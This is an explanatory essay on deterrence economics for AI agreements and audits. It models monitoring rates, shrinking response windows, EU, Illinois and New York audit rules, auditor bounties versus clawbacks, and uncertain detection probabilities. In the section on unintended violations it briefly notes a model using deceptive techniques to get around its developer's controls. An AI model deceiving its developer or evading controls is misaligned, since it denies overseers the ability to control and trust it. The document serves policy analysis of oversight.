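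Somebody may still violate an agreement even when the penalty should be large enough to deter them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates what happens then for two countries that have agreed to pause work on the most capable AI. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, it catches up after 12 months, and the leader can respond only if it finds out before then.

Each country values the pause at 2.5, a secret advance that nobody answers at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. Monitors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that they miss it for the whole window of w months is e^(−mw). Discovery leads to an open race. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

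(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5.

With a 12-month window, this requires m to be about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. The chance of catching a secret advance in time is then 32%. The basic game gives the same probability. A developer gains 0.7 over complying if it cheats undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, and 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) is 0.32.

At that rate neither country expects to gain by cheating, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Keeping the chance of success at or below β requires m to be at least ln(1/β) / w.

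| Aim | Discoveries per month | Chance that a secret advance succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Deter a calculating country | 0.032 | 68% |
| The most that both countries would pay for | 0.056 | 51% |
| Stop nine attempts in ten | 0.192 | 10% |
| Stop 99 in 100 | 0.384 | 1% |

Deterrence needs less monitoring than prevention because it only has to make cheating not worth the risk, and a 32% chance of losing a great deal is enough for that. Prevention has to stop a country that has already decided to cheat, perhaps because it misjudged the odds or valued victory more than anyone realized. At that point only the chance of discovery matters, not the size of the penalty. In Gan's example, stopping nine attempts in ten takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence, which is more than either country would agree to pay for.

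"Success" here means overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first after its pause ends, so the result matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan also chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

For an AI developer, the window is the time between a violation and irreversible harm. Suppose random deep audits occur at a constant average rate, each finds a violation with probability 0.8, and the stakes are the same as in the running example. If the auditor must catch the violation within the window, these are the average gaps between audits.

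| Window | Gap that deters | Gap that catches 90% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 43 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 11 months | 1 month |
| 1 month | 3.6 months | 11 days |

The requirements in the middle column are stricter than necessary for most violations, because a regulator can usually fine a company after the harm as well as before. The requirements in the right-hand column can't be loosened in this way, and meeting them would take faster audits than anyone could do, since reading a company's logs and interviewing its staff takes weeks.

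An auditor that wants to prevent a disaster therefore needs something other than frequent deep audits. It could require an outside check before the dangerous step, such as a review that a model must pass before the company's engineers may use it. Between checks, it could monitor computing use continuously. Random deep audits would then deter developers from lying during a check or evading it.

### Less time to respond

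Gan's title refers to the shrinking window. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later needs less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. In the example, the window falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The monitoring needed for deterrence rises from 0.032 discoveries per month to 0.045 and then 0.067. After 18.9 months, this monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

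That date is sensitive to the inputs. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the date moves earlier, to month 10.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it moves later, to month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. A rival country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up sooner, in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

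An audit rate that a law sets today may also become too low before the law comes up for revision. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer can do more with an untested model in the three months after an audit than it could in the same period a year earlier.

Gan also finds that the risk of discovery deters cheating only if the other side would act on it. With the example's payoffs, the leader prefers racing, worth 1.0, to waiting while its rival advances, worth 0.6. But Gan's model of AI progress comes from a scenario in which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With risks that high, the leader would rather keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating in the first six months of the pause. A regulator afraid to suspend its country's leading AI company would have the same problem.

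### Schedules, alerts and lotteries in current rules

The rules and proposals now in circulation rely mostly on the calendar and on warning signs.

| Rule or proposal | What leads to a deep audit | Random deep audits? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | an alert from scientists, or gaps in the developer's information | not required |
| Illinois law | the calendar, once a year from 2028 | not required |
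| New York's RAISE Act | no audit requirement; regular and incident reports only | not required |
| White House accord | companies hire outside auditors | none announced |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | the calendar, major changes and incidents | not in the recommended mix |

The EU's system is triggered. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for posing systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, these alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

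The AI Office may then evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to check compliance when the developer's documents and answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The phrase "in particular" seems to allow an evaluation without an alert. But the Office has to give its reasons when it asks for access, and it is an open question whether a court would accept random selection as a reason.

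In the models, the lack of a lottery could weaken deterrence. Suppose that the developer with a turnover of $20 billion would forfeit a gain of $100 million if caught, and that an evaluation finds 80% of violations. If the Commission imposed the full 3% fine, an evaluation probability of 0.18 would deter the developer. Without a lottery, the panel would have to notice at least 18% of violations, and the Office would have to follow up every alert. If the panel noticed only 10%, deterrence would also require a random floor of about 0.09, or one random evaluation of each developer every 11 years. If the fine were also only a tenth of the maximum, the floor would have to be 0.76.

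Once an evaluation starts, the implementing regulation allows access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, so that the questions stay secret and the tests can be reused. Examining a model shows what it can do now, but the Office has to ask for documents to learn whether the company ran a particular test in the past.

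Illinois has chosen scheduled audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Illinois's maximum fines are the same as New York's.

A guaranteed annual audit is far more than the running example requires, as long as it covers the whole year and the developer can't alter the records. The date can then be public, but the developer should not know which records the auditor will open. If a company put 40 new models or versions into internal use during the year, and the auditor picked ten at random to examine closely, each would have a 25% chance of a deep audit. The law's annual visit could therefore include a random audit without changing the timetable.

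The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also brings in outside auditors. Whether the accord adds much deterrence will depend on how those auditors choose what to examine, and a company that hires its own auditor has little reason to ask for surprise inspections.

Brundage and colleagues don't include a lottery in their recommended mix of reviews either. They do define four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how much they can prove. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

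An audit's place in that ranking affects its detection probability, d. An audit at the lowest level may be good at finding mistakes but poor at finding lies, so its d could be 0.8 for a careless developer and 0.1 for a dishonest one. With the stakes in the running example, a d of 0.1 is too low to deter the dishonest developer even if the auditor is always on site.

### Paying auditors when they find nothing

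Better audits cost more, so auditors need an incentive to do them. Bova and colleagues (2024) warn in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can destroy the market for good auditing.

In this model, auditors first choose whether to invest in thorough methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safely to work. A thorough auditor detects unsafe work with probability 0.6 but gets a payoff 1 lower than a careless auditor, who detects nothing. Companies caught working unsafely pay no fine, but they have to slow down and may lose the race to market. In the main simulations, they slow to half the speed of safe development.

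The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart. It can pay a bounty each time an auditor catches unsafe work, or pay every auditor and take the money back if it later learns that the auditor missed unsafe work. Bova and colleagues call the second method "Vigilant Incentives". The table shows what auditors earn with a payment of 1.2.

| Payment | How companies behave | Thorough auditor | Careless auditor |
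|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | unsafe under any auditor | −0.28 | 0 |
| Bounty | safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 |
| Payment with clawback | safe only under a thorough auditor | 0.2 | 0 |
| Payment with clawback | always safe | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the second row, companies behave well when they face a thorough auditor, so the auditor catches nobody and can't recover its investment. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because there are no violations to collect it on. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to unsafe work. A bounty did get an indifferent inspector to do some work in Buechel and Muehlheusser's model, where some people offended at any detection rate, but it fails here because companies can see how good the auditor is.

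The clawback partly fixes this by paying auditors for deterrence as well as for catches. In the last row, companies are safe anyway and a careless auditor earns more than a thorough one, so auditors gradually become careless until companies notice. In the simulations, some auditors in the risky cases always remain careless.

The clawback also requires the government to find out what auditors missed. Suppose it discovers only a share x of missed violations. A careless auditor then keeps the payment whenever a miss goes undiscovered, so an auditor earns more by being thorough only if the payment exceeds 1/x. The payment must be more than 2 if the government discovers half of the misses, and more than 10 if it discovers one in ten. The government may never learn of a skipped safety test that causes no accident, so having a second team repeat a random sample of audits could save more than it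 costs.

Bova and colleagues simulate 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, each copying whichever of its peers does best. Cutting the number of companies to about ten weakens the benefit, but cutting the auditors to about ten makes no difference. The trap doesn't depend on copying, because a company that works out its best reply to a thorough auditor will also behave well and leave the bounty unclaimed.

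Illinois does not allow an auditor's pay to depend on the results of the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). This rules out both a bounty for finding violations and extra pay for a clean report. A developer could still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent with standard terms of engagement.

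### Five developers instead of a hundred

The running example has 100 developers, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The deterrence threshold still holds for five companies, or for one, because it describes a single developer's decision. The equilibrium violation rate of 10% makes much less sense for so small a group, because 10% of five developers is half a developer.

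When there are few developers, the number of audits selected by lottery also varies widely from quarter to quarter. With five developers and an audit probability of 0.25 each quarter, the auditor has no deep audits in 24% of quarters and three or more in 10%. An auditor with two teams would be unable to carry out all the audits it had promised about once every two and a half years. Holding the lottery among each developer's models and records, instead of among developers, avoids this problem.

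The auditor may not need to choose which developers to audit. If a violation can gain a developer $100 million, a permanent team of auditors at each of five companies would be cheap by comparison. A shortage of skilled people or access is more likely to be the limit than money. Inspectors who share an office with a company for years may come to share its staff's views, but moving them between companies at random dates would help.

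### Violations nobody intended

Deterrence works on people who know they are breaking a rule. A developer may instead break one unknowingly, by running a test badly, overlooking a dangerous ability or losing track of which model its engineers are using. It may even be deceived by its own model, and New York's list of critical safety incidents includes a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls. The threat of an audit can't deter these failures, however likely the audit is, because the developer didn't choose them.

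Penalties can still lead a company to take more care. Suppose careful procedures cost 2 per period and cut the chance of an accidental violation from 0.3 to 0.1, and that a company loses 40 if an auditor finds a violation. The procedures are worth their cost once the chance that a violation is detected reaches 2 / (0.2 × 40), or 0.25. If an audit detects a violation with probability d = 0.8, the audit probability has to be at least about 0.31. An audit probability of 0.25 would therefore deter deliberate violations but would not give this company enough reason to adopt the careful procedures.

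The law might not punish honest mistakes at all. The EU can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, and New York exempts statements about risk that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. These rules are fair to honest developers, but dishonest ones can falsely claim that they made a mistake. If half of all caught violators escaped any penalty and kept their gain this way, it would have the same effect as halving d, and the deterrence threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

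Accidental violations strengthen the case for triggered audits, because a company that doesn't know it is in violation isn't trying to avoid setting off an alert. An alert system that a company determined to cheat could evade nine times out of ten might still catch most accidents.

### Audits that miss what they look for

All these calculations need a value for d, and nobody has a good one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the science of evaluating AI models is still young. Even with full access to the right model, inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties. In the two years since, evaluators' tools have improved, but the models they have to evaluate have also become more capable.

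Repeating an audit helps only if the second one could find what the first one missed. Two independent audits that each detect a violation with probability d = 0.4 find 64% of violations between them. If both use the same test and the model passes it both times for the same bad reason, they still find only 40%.

Checks that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and their failures were fully independent, the six together would have an 88% chance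 of exposing it, compared with 66% for the three that rely on people.

Those three are the ones inspectors could use soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until there has been much more research. How well interviews and whistleblowing work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A skipped test at a company with thousands of staff is probably harder to hide than a state secret, but only a few engineers might know about it.

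A regulator can also raise d by choosing rules that are easy to check. Suppose auditors have a 0.95 probability of establishing whether a developer lodged its test results with an outside laboratory before using a model, but only a 0.3 probability of establishing whether the model is dangerous. With the running example's stakes, enforcing the first rule requires an audit probability of 0.21, while enforcing a ban on using dangerous models requires 0.67. The easier rule protects people only if the tests measure the right thing. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector can confirm that a model scored below the limit on a risk test without anyone knowing whether that limit keeps people safe.
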